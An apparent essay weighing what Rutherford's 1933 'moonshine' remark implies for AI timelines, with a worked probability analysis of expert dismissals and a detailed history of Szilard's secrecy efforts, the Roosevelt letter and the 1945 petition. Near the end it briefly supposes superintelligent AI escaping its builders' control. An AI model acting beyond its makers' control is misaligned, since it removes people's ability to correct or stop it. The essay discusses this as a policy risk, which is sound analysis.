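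- **2 December 1942.** Fermi's team in Chicago starts, controls and stops the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Graphite slows the neutrons so that more of them split the rare uranium-235, and k rises just above 1. Albert Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, stresses that it was a quantitative experiment, in which Fermi decided on every cautious step and every measurement.
- **16 July 1945.** The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, eleven years and ten months after Rutherford's speech. Its fuel is plutonium, an element that nobody had identified in 1933 and that reactors descended from Fermi's had made out of uranium-238.

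## What one failed dismissal shows about timelines

Rutherford, who was right about protons, was wrong about atomic energy. People who retell the story use it to support three conclusions about AI, sometimes together, though they need very different amounts of evidence: an expert's "never" can be wrong, experts who say "never" usually are wrong, and superintelligent AI may therefore be close.

One case shows that an expert's "never" can be wrong, and AI researchers have said things close to "never". In 2016 AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford University, reported that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell replied in *Human Compatible*, in a passage reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), that the report gave no argument or evidence. He added that it is hard to see what could show that no physically possible arrangement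 of atoms outperforms the human brain. Rutherford's dismissal failed even though he had measurements of how often protons missed, so a dismissal with no measurements behind it deserves less trust.

One case can't show how often such dismissals fail. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke claimed in his First Law, which opens the same review, that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Rutherford, who was 62, fits the description. The reviewer invokes the law half in jest, but it's worth working out what would have to be true for it to hold.

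### How far a dismissal should lower the odds

Suppose that, before asking any expert, you give a technology a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Suppose also that experts dismiss 90% of the technologies that don't arrive in that time and 30% of those that do. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 arrive and 900 don't. The experts dismiss 30 of the 100 and 810 of the 900, which makes 840 dismissals. Since 30 of those 840 technologies arrive, a dismissal lowers the chance from 10% to about 3.6%. As a formula:

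P(arrives, given a dismissal) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036

The experts in this example are well worth consulting. They decline to dismiss 160 technologies, and 70 of those arrive, or 44%. But their dismissals don't bring the chance to zero. How close they bring it depends on the share of successful technologies that they wrongly dismiss:

| Share of arriving technologies that experts dismiss | Chance of arrival after a dismissal |
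|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 10% |

Rutherford's mistake rules out only the top row. It doesn't help anyone choose between 5% and 60%, which give answers that differ by a factor of eleven.

In the bottom row, experts dismiss successes and failures at the same rate, so their opinion carries no information and the chance stays at 10%. Ignoring a dismissal only returns you to your earlier estimate. A dismissal would raise a technology's chance only if experts dismissed successes at a higher rate than failures. For Clarke's law to hold, the difference would have to be much larger. Even if experts dismissed all 100 successes, they would have to dismiss fewer than 100 of the 900 failures for a dismissed technology to be more likely than not to arrive.

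So Rutherford's mistake is no reason to think that AI is near. That conclusion needs separate evidence about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made much the same point while arguing against Brooks. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) says that reversing an unreliable predictor's claims doesn't necessarily give a reliable prediction.

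The number of experts who dismiss a technology matters less when they share the same reasons. Three independent dismissals, each as informative as the one in the example, would lower the chance to about 0.4%. But Rabi and the two chemists who backed Rutherford in 1933 based their judgments on the same technical limits as he did, so their agreement added little.

An essay in UnHerd argues that an educated person who couldn't judge the physics at the time should have been significantly uncertain, and a bit scared. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, had argued as early as 1909 that atoms could yield useful energy, and Rutherford disagreed. The essay recommends the same attitude to AI, where Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction and Yann LeCun, who shares their nickname "godfather of AI", calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". That advice seems right but incomplete,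 because a 2% chance and a 60% chance both leave the outcome uncertain, yet they may call for different policies.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so even the smaller number can matter. For a technology that threatens the species, he suggests a very crude upper limit equal to the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. If the 3.6% is correct and only one such arrival in a hundred would be catastrophic, the risk is 0.036%, or 3,600 times Price's limit. The multiple means little, because it compares a rate per flight with an event that happens once, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the risk to be negligible. Russell used the moonshine story in a similar way in 2014, when his argument required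 only that the possibility be more than infinitesimal.

### The forecasts people remember

To replace the invented 30% with a real figure, someone would have to collect experts' dismissals before anyone knew the outcomes, wait, and count. Speakers instead start from a technology that succeeded and look for someone who had doubted it. This creates a selection effect, because people remember the wrong dismissals and forget the experts who correctly said that a device wouldn't work. Adding more famous wrong dismissals to the collection wouldn't show whether experts wrongly dismiss 5% of successful technologies or 60%.

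In 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that judging whether he forecast badly would require a wider, unbiased sample of his predictions, not just an apparent failure that caught someone's eye. A forecaster who gives ten different things a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen. A reader commenting on the reply defends Yudkowsky and Ord, arguing that if experts who privately believe in a 10% chance have reasons to say "remote" in public, nobody can tell from their statements whether a technology is close. That is a fair point about listening to experts, but it doesn't show that Fermi's 10% was a mistake.

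People also forget failed predictions of early success. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion power within two decades. No fusion power station was running even fifty years later. Like Rutherford, Bhabha was an eminent nuclear physicist speaking in public about the future of his own field, but people warning about AI don't cite him.

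Forecasts about AI have also been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Lanier describes a cycle in which researchers promise too much, funders lose patience, and start-ups and careers collapse. The field calls the collapse an AI winter. Bostrom, in a passage that MIRI quotes, says that the expected date of human-level AI has receded by one year per year since the 1940s. He suggests that predicting twenty years ahead suits forecasters because it is near enough to attract attention and may be about as long as the rest of their careers.

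The closest thing to a systematic count is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 AI predictions, which Brooks cited. It covers forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, so it is mainly a record of people who expected success. It doesn't measure how often experts reject technologies that later work. Bostrom thinks both kinds of error have occurred in AI. He writes that sceptics who said machines would "never" do some particular thing have repeatedly been wrong, but that practitioners have more typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work robustly in the real world. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks discussed an adage he likes that covers both errors: people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

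### What the "hours" measure

Selection also affects the most striking number in the moonshine story, the gap of hours between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's walk. Even if Szilard took his walk the morning after the speech, the gap is that short only when measured from that speech. Rutherford had also publicly doubted atomic power in 1914 and 1923, nineteen and ten years before the walk. A famous scientist who repeats an opinion throughout his career is likely to have repeated it not long before somebody refutes it.

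Only the idea of the chain reaction came within hours of the speech. Brooks's "centuries" was an estimate of when a machine would exist, so it should be compared with the nine years from the speech to Fermi's reactor, or the nearly twelve to the bomb. Twelve years is still far short of centuries, so Russell's reply to Brooks holds, but it is long enough that people would have had some time to react.

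The bomb was also abrupt in how much energy it released per kilogram. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, compared nuclear weapons with earlier explosives. Chemists had improved energy per kilogram only modestly over many centuries. The first nuclear weapons raised it several thousandfold, which AI Impacts equated to roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, since the first bombs were extremely expensive. A forecaster who had extended the curve for chemical explosives from 1940 to 1945 would have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A physicist who had followed the work on uranium since 1939 would have done much better, because the relevant evidence was in neutron counts.

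### Brooks, Myhrvold and Etzioni

Brooks based his estimate of "centuries" on a list of requirements. He argued in his Robohub essay that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. He also wouldn't believe in a simulated human cortex within fifty years until he saw a simulated worm's brain produce all of the worm's behaviour.

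Russell answered Brooks's estimate of centuries with the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, but in the same comment he also disputed Brooks's list of the inventions a dangerous system would need. He wrote that the main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a goal that people had specified badly. Such a machine needs no malice, and it needs no body if it can act through the internet. This objection bears more directly on Brooks's estimate than the Rutherford story does, because his reason for expecting centuries is weaker if a dangerous system needs fewer inventions than he supposed.

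Sotala replied to Brooks too, in a blog comment. He found it curious that Brooks said nobody knew when human-level AI would come and then, in the next paragraph, was very confident that it was too far off to worry about. Sotala took his own study to mean that nobody should be confident in either direction. MIRI draws a comparison with someone in 1850 who knew the long record of failed flying machines. That person had good grounds to doubt that one would fly within sixty years, but not to say that flight was centuries away. MIRI concedes that people thinking about AI may instead be in the position of someone in 1750.

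Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, took part in the same Edge exchange, and Russell borrowed from him the phrase "miracle of understanding" for an insight like Szilard's. Russell replied that a miracle can come within hours, so AI's need for miracles does not necessarily mean a long wait. According to Boyle (2025) in *Prediction*, Myhrvold said at an event in March 2025 that human-level AI was perhaps three to five miracles away, one of which was the ability to create a new abstract concept, give it meaning and reason about it. He said this could happen tomorrow or take another ten years, or might have happened that night without anyone telling the public.

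The timeline depends heavily on how many miracles AI still needs. Suppose insights of this size arrive at random, once every five years on average. If AI needs one more, there is an 18% chance of getting it within a year and an 86% chance within ten. If AI needs four, the chance of getting them all is 14% within ten years and less than one in ten thousand within one. On Myhrvold's own count, "tomorrow" is therefore very unlikely, unless a laboratory already has most of the missing insights or each one speeds up the next. Nuclear energy also needed more than one insight, since Szilard's idea was useless until chemists in Berlin discovered fission by accident.

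Etzioni objected in 2016 that most of the specialists he asked expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had asked when it would arrive but not about its dangers. Bostrom had asked about danger in his own survey, and more than half of the leading researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom also thought his respondents put too little probability on late dates, and wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

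MIRI had told the Edge contributors the same thing two years earlier. According to its article *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050 as the median year for an even chance of human-level AI. Bostrom and the article's author, who were among the most vocal in warning about AI, both expected it later than that.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, and said "time will tell" about the remaining differences. He didn't address the comparison with Rutherford. He later argued that signs of approaching human-level AI, which he called canaries, would leave ample time to respond. A critic in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied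 that if these signs don't leave ample time, people should start worrying much sooner.

### Yudkowsky's argument that nobody will see it coming

Etzioni's canaries are useful only if people can recognise them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people can't. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) he meant, roughly, human-level AI. He began with people who failed to foresee their own success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that someone who can't yet see how to do a thing feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, and so gives the same answer.

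Outsiders are in a worse position than Wright or Fermi to predict when a technology will arrive, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away. A physicist outside the project could still have thought it was while the reactor was running in a Chicago squash court.

Yudkowsky also thinks that researchers judge how far away advanced AI is by how hard their work feels with present tools. He asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. He suggests that Rutherford called atomic energy moonshine because splitting atoms was so laborious in 1933. This is a guess, and Rutherford's arithmetic about protons explains the remark better, although he based it on the tools of 1933.

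Yudkowsky's most telling evidence comes from a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60% on these puzzles. Within months a new method reached about 70%, and Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90% in 2019, not long after the two years ran out. The Winograd forecast was only narrowly right, and it came from someone who had agreed that AGI was decades away.

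Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance within 44 years, while those asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave 121 years. Yudkowsky concludes that people were giving numbers they had no way to estimate. A reader suggests a less damning explanation, that the second group had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs and felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. Either way, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is a poor basis for saying that there is plenty of time.

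*Failures in technology forecasting* objects that the argument's examples, Wright and Fermi, are hand-picked. One reader, who expected AI to take longer than Yudkowsky did, granted that a secret project might be far ahead but replied that the lack of any sign of one still counts as weak evidence against it.

Another reader describes someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start, and it's still twenty rolls just before the one comes up. If a technology has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a forecaster who says "twenty years on average" every year until it arrives has made no mistake. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the end may come without warning, but it also means that experts can't be blamed for failing to notice. They would be at fault only if they treated the average of twenty years as a guarantee, because the technology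 has a 23% chance of arriving within five years.

Grace (2021) disputes the premise that the evidence will look much the same until the end. She expects the evidence and public discussion of it to keep developing until AGI arrives, so that people can choose when to act during a gradual escalation. Events since 2017 support her view. Yudkowsky expected that people would not feel able to say AGI was ten years away until very near the end, and then only if the signs were blatant, but heads of AI companies now publicly give estimates of under ten years. He may still be right that no single event will settle the argument, since researchers disagree about what today's systems show.

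### One missing insight or a measured trend

Rolling a die is a good model for a technology that lacks one insight. Nothing visible changes between rolls, so the date can't be predicted from the past. If AI is like that, the moonshine story is a close analogy, and a specialist who promises decades of safety is claiming to know something nobody knows, as is anyone who uses the same reasoning to say that AI is near.

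If progress instead follows a measurable trend, forecasters have better evidence than an anecdote from 1933. They mostly lacked it in 2014, when MIRI wrote that most branches of AI, unlike computer chess, had no easy measure of progress, so nobody had the data to draw a curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, now has such a curve. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR has found that the horizon on its tasks, which are largely software work, doubles within months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Myhrvold made his count of miracles, and has grown well beyond that since.

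Progress that is smooth on average can include sudden jumps on particular tasks. Only a few years before a program beat the best players at the board game Go, some forecasters expected this to take another decade or more. An advance that looks sudden from outside may also have been developing for a long time. In *The Myth Buster*, Brooks says that the pieces of deep learning, the method behind today's models, had been around for over forty years when it took off in 2012. He also says that the recent advances had been "bubbling up" since about 2017.

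How long the trend lasts also depends on its cause. If it came only from larger computers, it would last as long as companies could afford to build them, without any new insight like Szilard's. But better algorithms have also contributed substantially, which fits Brooks's view in 2014 that more computing alone would not be enough. He expected progress to take centuries because it needed new ideas, but so far those ideas have come much faster than he expected.

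The trend makes the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark less necessary, because measurements already contradict anyone who says today that AI can't advance quickly. The story is still useful against the narrower claim that the curve will flatten before superintelligent AI because some essential ability is missing. The lack of that ability could stop the trend for decades, or one good idea could supply it next week.

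In 2014, Lanier called it absurd to infer from your acceleration that you will soon arrive if you don't know where the goal is, and this limit also applies to measured trends. Fermi knew his goal was to bring k to 1. By late 1942 he was measuring neutrons as each layer of uranium and graphite went onto the pile, and could calculate in advance which layer would reach that point. For METR's curve, nobody has shown what time horizon, if any, corresponds to superintelligent AI.

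## What Szilard did with his early warning

The moonshine story usually ends with Szilard crossing the road, but he spent the next twelve years acting on his idea, mostly among people who thought his efforts were premature. In 2015 MIRI published a 72-page case study by Katja Grace, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, to check whether he had predicted nuclear weapons years ahead and reduced the danger from them. According to the conclusions listed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), he predicted well, but much of what he did made little difference.

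### A secret patent and a search without money

In 1932 Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel written in 1913 in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. The book let him picture atomic war, so he wanted his 1934 patent kept secret. British law allowed this only if he assigned the patent to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty for free. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard warned officials of a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. He also lost goodwill among British physicists, who suspected him of using the patent to make money from science.

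Szilard's reason for patenting the nuclear chain reaction is uncertain. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in 2014 that Szilard hoped military officials would look closely at the idea and pay for research (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Szilard's own account mentions only secrecy as a motive. Grace leaves the question open and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military. The patent document stayed secret, but chemists in Berlin discovered fission without it.

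Szilard had no more luck with his colleagues. When he told the physicist Patrick Blackett that somebody ought to test a large mass of beryllium, Blackett replied that such fantastic ideas might get money in Russia but not in England. Szilard then planned to have an assistant test all ninety-two elements one by one. He took the plan to the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann, who asked how much he needed. Szilard said £2,000, which was about $10,000 at the time. Weizmann consulted another chemist, who thought the experiment worth doing, but Szilard heard nothing more. When Szilard and Weizmann met again in Washington after Hiroshima, Weizmann told him he had tried to raise the money and failed.

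The sceptics had good reason to doubt the reactions Szilard proposed, none of which could have sustained a chain, but less reason to ignore his request for a plan in case he was right. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, and suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Weart reports that leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy entirely alien.

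It may have been lucky that Szilard lacked the £2,000. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says that Szilard was later glad he hadn't begun the search in Britain, since it might have led to a German bomb before a British or American one. An assistant testing every element would have reached uranium, perhaps by 1936. He might well have missed fission, as Fermi's group did. But if he had noticed it and the news had got out, German physicists would have had several more years to work on a bomb before and during the war.

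One cheap experiment from this period later proved useful. In the summer of 1934, when St Bartholomew's Hospital in London had little use for its radium, Szilard borrowed it and worked with a young physicist there, T. A. Chalmers. They showed that gamma rays from radium knock slow neutrons out of beryllium.

### Fermi's ten percent

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton. He saw at once that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus should give off neutrons, and he wanted to ask the two people most likely to have the same thought, Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, to keep the idea from the Germans. But he caught a cold and lay in bed with a fever for a week or more. By the time he recovered, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction himself and had discussed it at a private meeting in Washington.

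Szilard asked Rabi to pass on his request for secrecy to Fermi, Rabi's colleague at Columbia University. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that somebody could then make a chain reaction, which he put at ten percent. Rabi answered that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

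The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* skips the more than five years between the street corner in 1933 and this conversation. Fermi was estimating whether a newly discovered reaction released neutrons, in reply to someone who wanted him to keep quiet about it. He wasn't dismissing the idea Szilard had in London. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Fermi lost the argument over publication, but he won it in the spring of 1939 and lost it only a year later.

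As Szilard remembered it, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking every precaution. They could have agreed on the ten percent chance and still disagreed about secrecy. Rabi's answer is persuasive because physicists could find out within weeks whether fission released neutrons, and if it didn't, they would have lost very little by waiting to publish.

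Szilard needed a gram of radium to test whether uranium emits neutrons when it fissions. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one, an inventor, and rented the radium. Lindemann sent a block of beryllium from Oxford, and Columbia let Szilard work there for three months. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn put the radium inside the beryllium to produce slow neutrons, which they aimed at uranium. Any fast neutrons that came out had to be from fission, and they saw them in a single afternoon. Fermi's experiment had been going badly because his source emitted fast neutrons, which were hard to tell apart from those from fission. It worked once he borrowed Szilard's source.

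### The attempt to stop publication

Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February that Americans were discussing whether to withhold such results, and he promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

In the middle of March, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. The Columbia physicists sent their results to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that science depended on open publication, but he said that this was a democracy and accepted the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to wait. Almost at once they learned that Joliot's group had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

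Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can grow. On 31 March he and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal much like the one from 1935. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that they got credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised British support. Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret. The editor of the *Physical Review* was already helping.

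Joliot's group refused to join the pact. According to Weart, they thought a bomb was many years away, and they disliked secrecy on principle. They also needed to be first with their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the margins of Columbia were behind the pact, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. They had also read an American press release that wrongly described their result as a confirmation of one already announced in Washington. Joliot wrote in his last cable that his opinion was to publish now.

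At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of physics, had to decide whether to publish. Rabi had told Szilard that his position there would become impossible if he alone held out against publication. When Rabi learned that a physicist in Illinois knew about the work, he concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told the physicist himself and sworn him to secrecy. Pegram decided to publish.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French paper, which estimated between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In London, G. P. Thomson, whom Szilard had failed to interest in 1934, decided to warn the British government. Three German scientists alerted their own authorities in two separate letters. Grace concludes that the paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart makes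 the weaker and better supported claim that it set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Weart thinks that Szilard's group came "within an inch of success". That probably exaggerates how much they could have gained, since everyone already knew about fission itself. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) quotes a postwar letter in which Ernest Lawrence argued that discoveries come more or less simultaneously wherever there are enough scientists, and that his laboratory would have found fission within weeks if the Germans had hidden it. Counting fission neutrons was harder, and only the Paris and Columbia groups were trying, so a delay of several months seems possible, but it would have held up the British as well as the Germans.

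The physicists adopted secrecy in 1940. In February Szilard wrote a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would work, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Szilard also saw that withholding papers was hardest on young physicists with no reputation, and suggested paying them extra to compensate. The government left the matter to the scientists. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner, began asking journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

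Grace's interview with Wellerstein supports her finding that secrecy was among Szilard's more successful efforts. Wellerstein calls it Szilard's most important role, because Breit's system grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. MIRI commissioned the interview for the same study, so it is not fully independent evidence. Szilard thought the later secrecy did harm. Officials forbade the chemist Harold Urey to discuss the separation of uranium-235 with Szilard or Fermi, and Szilard believed this was why no American physicist could tell the government that a uranium bomb was feasible.

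### The graphite measurements

The most consequential secret may have been Fermi's measurement, in the spring of 1940, of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram took Szilard's side this time, and Fermi complied.

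In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Many later writers have blamed Bothe's mistake for the German failure. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by researchers led by Patrick Park at Princeton, lists the historian Richard Rhodes among those who have said that the mistake may have diverted the programme.

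Park's team disputes that story. According to a summary from the journal's publisher, EPJ, equally pessimistic tests in January 1941 discouraged both Bothe and Fermi from using graphite. The Americans could go ahead only because later that year they found a petroleum coke in Pennsylvania with exceptionally little boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. If this is right, Fermi's figure might have made the Germans doubt Bothe's result, but they would still have needed purer graphite. Grace's conclusion allows for this. She thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways things could have gone, but may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons.

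### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, and they drove to Long Island to find him. After some discussion the plan became a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. The letter, dated 2 August, described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as "almost certain" in the immediate future, as quoted in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023).

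The economist Alexander Sachs didn't deliver the letter to Roosevelt until October. Roosevelt then appointed a committee on uranium, which met on 21 October. Szilard hadn't planned to ask for money, but when the Army's representative asked how much he needed, he said about $2,000 for graphite. The officer replied at length that armies need two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale wins wars anyway. When Wigner remarked that in that case somebody should perhaps cut the Army's budget, the officer agreed to provide the $2,000.

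The committee eventually provided $6,000 in the spring of 1940. Szilard later found it incredible that for most of a year before then, nobody in the United States had run an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved its group of scientific advisers. He feared trouble with Congress if the money turned out to be wasted, because Szilard and Fermi weren't American citizens and Wigner had only recently become one. By Szilard's account, this stopped the work for another six months.

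Wellerstein and Grace both disagree with the common claim in popular histories that the letter started the Manhattan Project. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, for example, says that the letter set off a chain reaction of its own, which led in slow motion to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By early 1941 the American committee thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. A similar British committee, known as MAUD, concluded that the United States could build one fairly easily and sent over a report, but the American chairman did not share it. A British emissary, Mark Oliphant, then came to see what had happened to the report. He and others convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research. Bush took over the uranium work, and by the end of 1942 it was a real bomb programme.

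The evidence favours Wellerstein and Grace's view of what turned a small research effort into a crash programme. As Wellerstein allows, the letter may still have saved some time by drawing physicists into the work before they joined other war research.

### The petition of July 1945

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard, now at the Chicago laboratory that had built the first reactor, asked himself what the bomb was for. He wrote a memorandum warning that using the bomb could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Einstein again supplied a letter of introduction, and Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but the President died on 12 April.

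Szilard didn't know anyone close to Harry Truman, so he looked for a colleague from Truman's home area, Kansas City, and had an appointment at the White House three days later. Truman's staff sent him on to James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. Szilard said that a demonstration of the bomb would help make Russia an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, Russia had no uranium. He also said that Congress would want to see what it had got for two billion dollars, and that a show of strength might make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard was rarely as depressed as he was walking back to the station.

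In early July he circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japanese cities. More than fifty people in Chicago signed the first version, including all the leading physicists. According to the Nuclear Museum, the later text was milder and said that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified at least until the Allies had published their terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. The Army accused Szilard of breaking secrecy by mentioning in the petition that a bomb existed. Groves had distrusted him for years and had ordered agents to follow him. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (2015) reproduces a draft order, never sent, to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war.

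The petition didn't prevent the attacks of 6 and 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so Szilard's forecast proved better than Byrnes's. Szilard later conceded part of Byrnes's case, saying that a government makes policy only under pressure and that a bomb nobody knew about would have created none.

### Readiness or haste

Wellerstein credits Szilard with being ready, and this readiness was partly practical. The neutron source came from his 1934 experiment, and the 1939 secrecy plan came from his 1935 letter. His early start gave him little advantage in the physics itself, since Fermi and Joliot each thought of the chain reaction within weeks of hearing about fission, without five years of preparation. Szilard was years ahead of them only in thinking about what to do if it worked, but he lacked the standing to make others follow him. An acquaintance quoted in The Nuclear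 World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* says he often spoke in paradoxes that people didn't always understand.

A harsher reading is that he mainly hastened the weapon he feared. He urged the American government to act because he expected a German bomb, and Germany never came close to building one. But if Wellerstein is right that the letter to Roosevelt mattered little, sending it can't have hastened the bomb much. Szilard contributed more through his work on the graphite reactor, which led to the reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, and the case for building it came from Britain. Without Szilard, the United States would probably still have had a bomb within a few years of 1945.

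He also had to decide based on what he knew in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany was about to start a war, and nobody could tell how far its physicists had got, so his fear of a German bomb was reasonable. But the American programme this fear helped to justify continued after Germany was beaten, and by then Szilard could no longer influence how the government used its bombs.

### Deliberate use and loss of control

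The bombs killed people because a government decided to drop them, and they worked as their designers intended. Speakers such as Russell, Harris and Yudkowsky mostly fear that superintelligent AI will do things its makers never wanted and can't stop. Szilard mostly tried to determine who would have the weapon, by keeping results from dictatorships and making sure they didn't build it before the Allies did. Neither measure protects anyone from an AI system that its builders can't control, and secrecy could make matters worse by hiding the system's faults from outside researchers who might notice them.

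Persuading a government to hold back might be easier with AI, because no government stands to gain from a system that escapes its control, whereas Byrnes saw a use for the bomb. But officials would first have to believe in the danger. The Army could show what a bomb does by exploding one in a desert, but nobody can safely demonstrate a full loss of control over superintelligent AI.

Szilard's experience is more directly relevant when the worry is deliberate misuse, such as the engineered pathogens and cyberattacks that Russell described to Gilman. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, suggests that the history may be useful to people working on synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI. A biologist who learns how to make a virus more dangerous faces much the same choice about publishing as Joliot did.

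The difference matters most for races between countries. Szilard could argue in 1939 that an Allied bomb would deter Germany from using its own, so building one first had some value even if the weapon was terrible. If the main danger from advanced AI is losing control of it, a country that hurries to beat its rival gets no such protection and has less time to make its own system safe.

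## When preparation has to start

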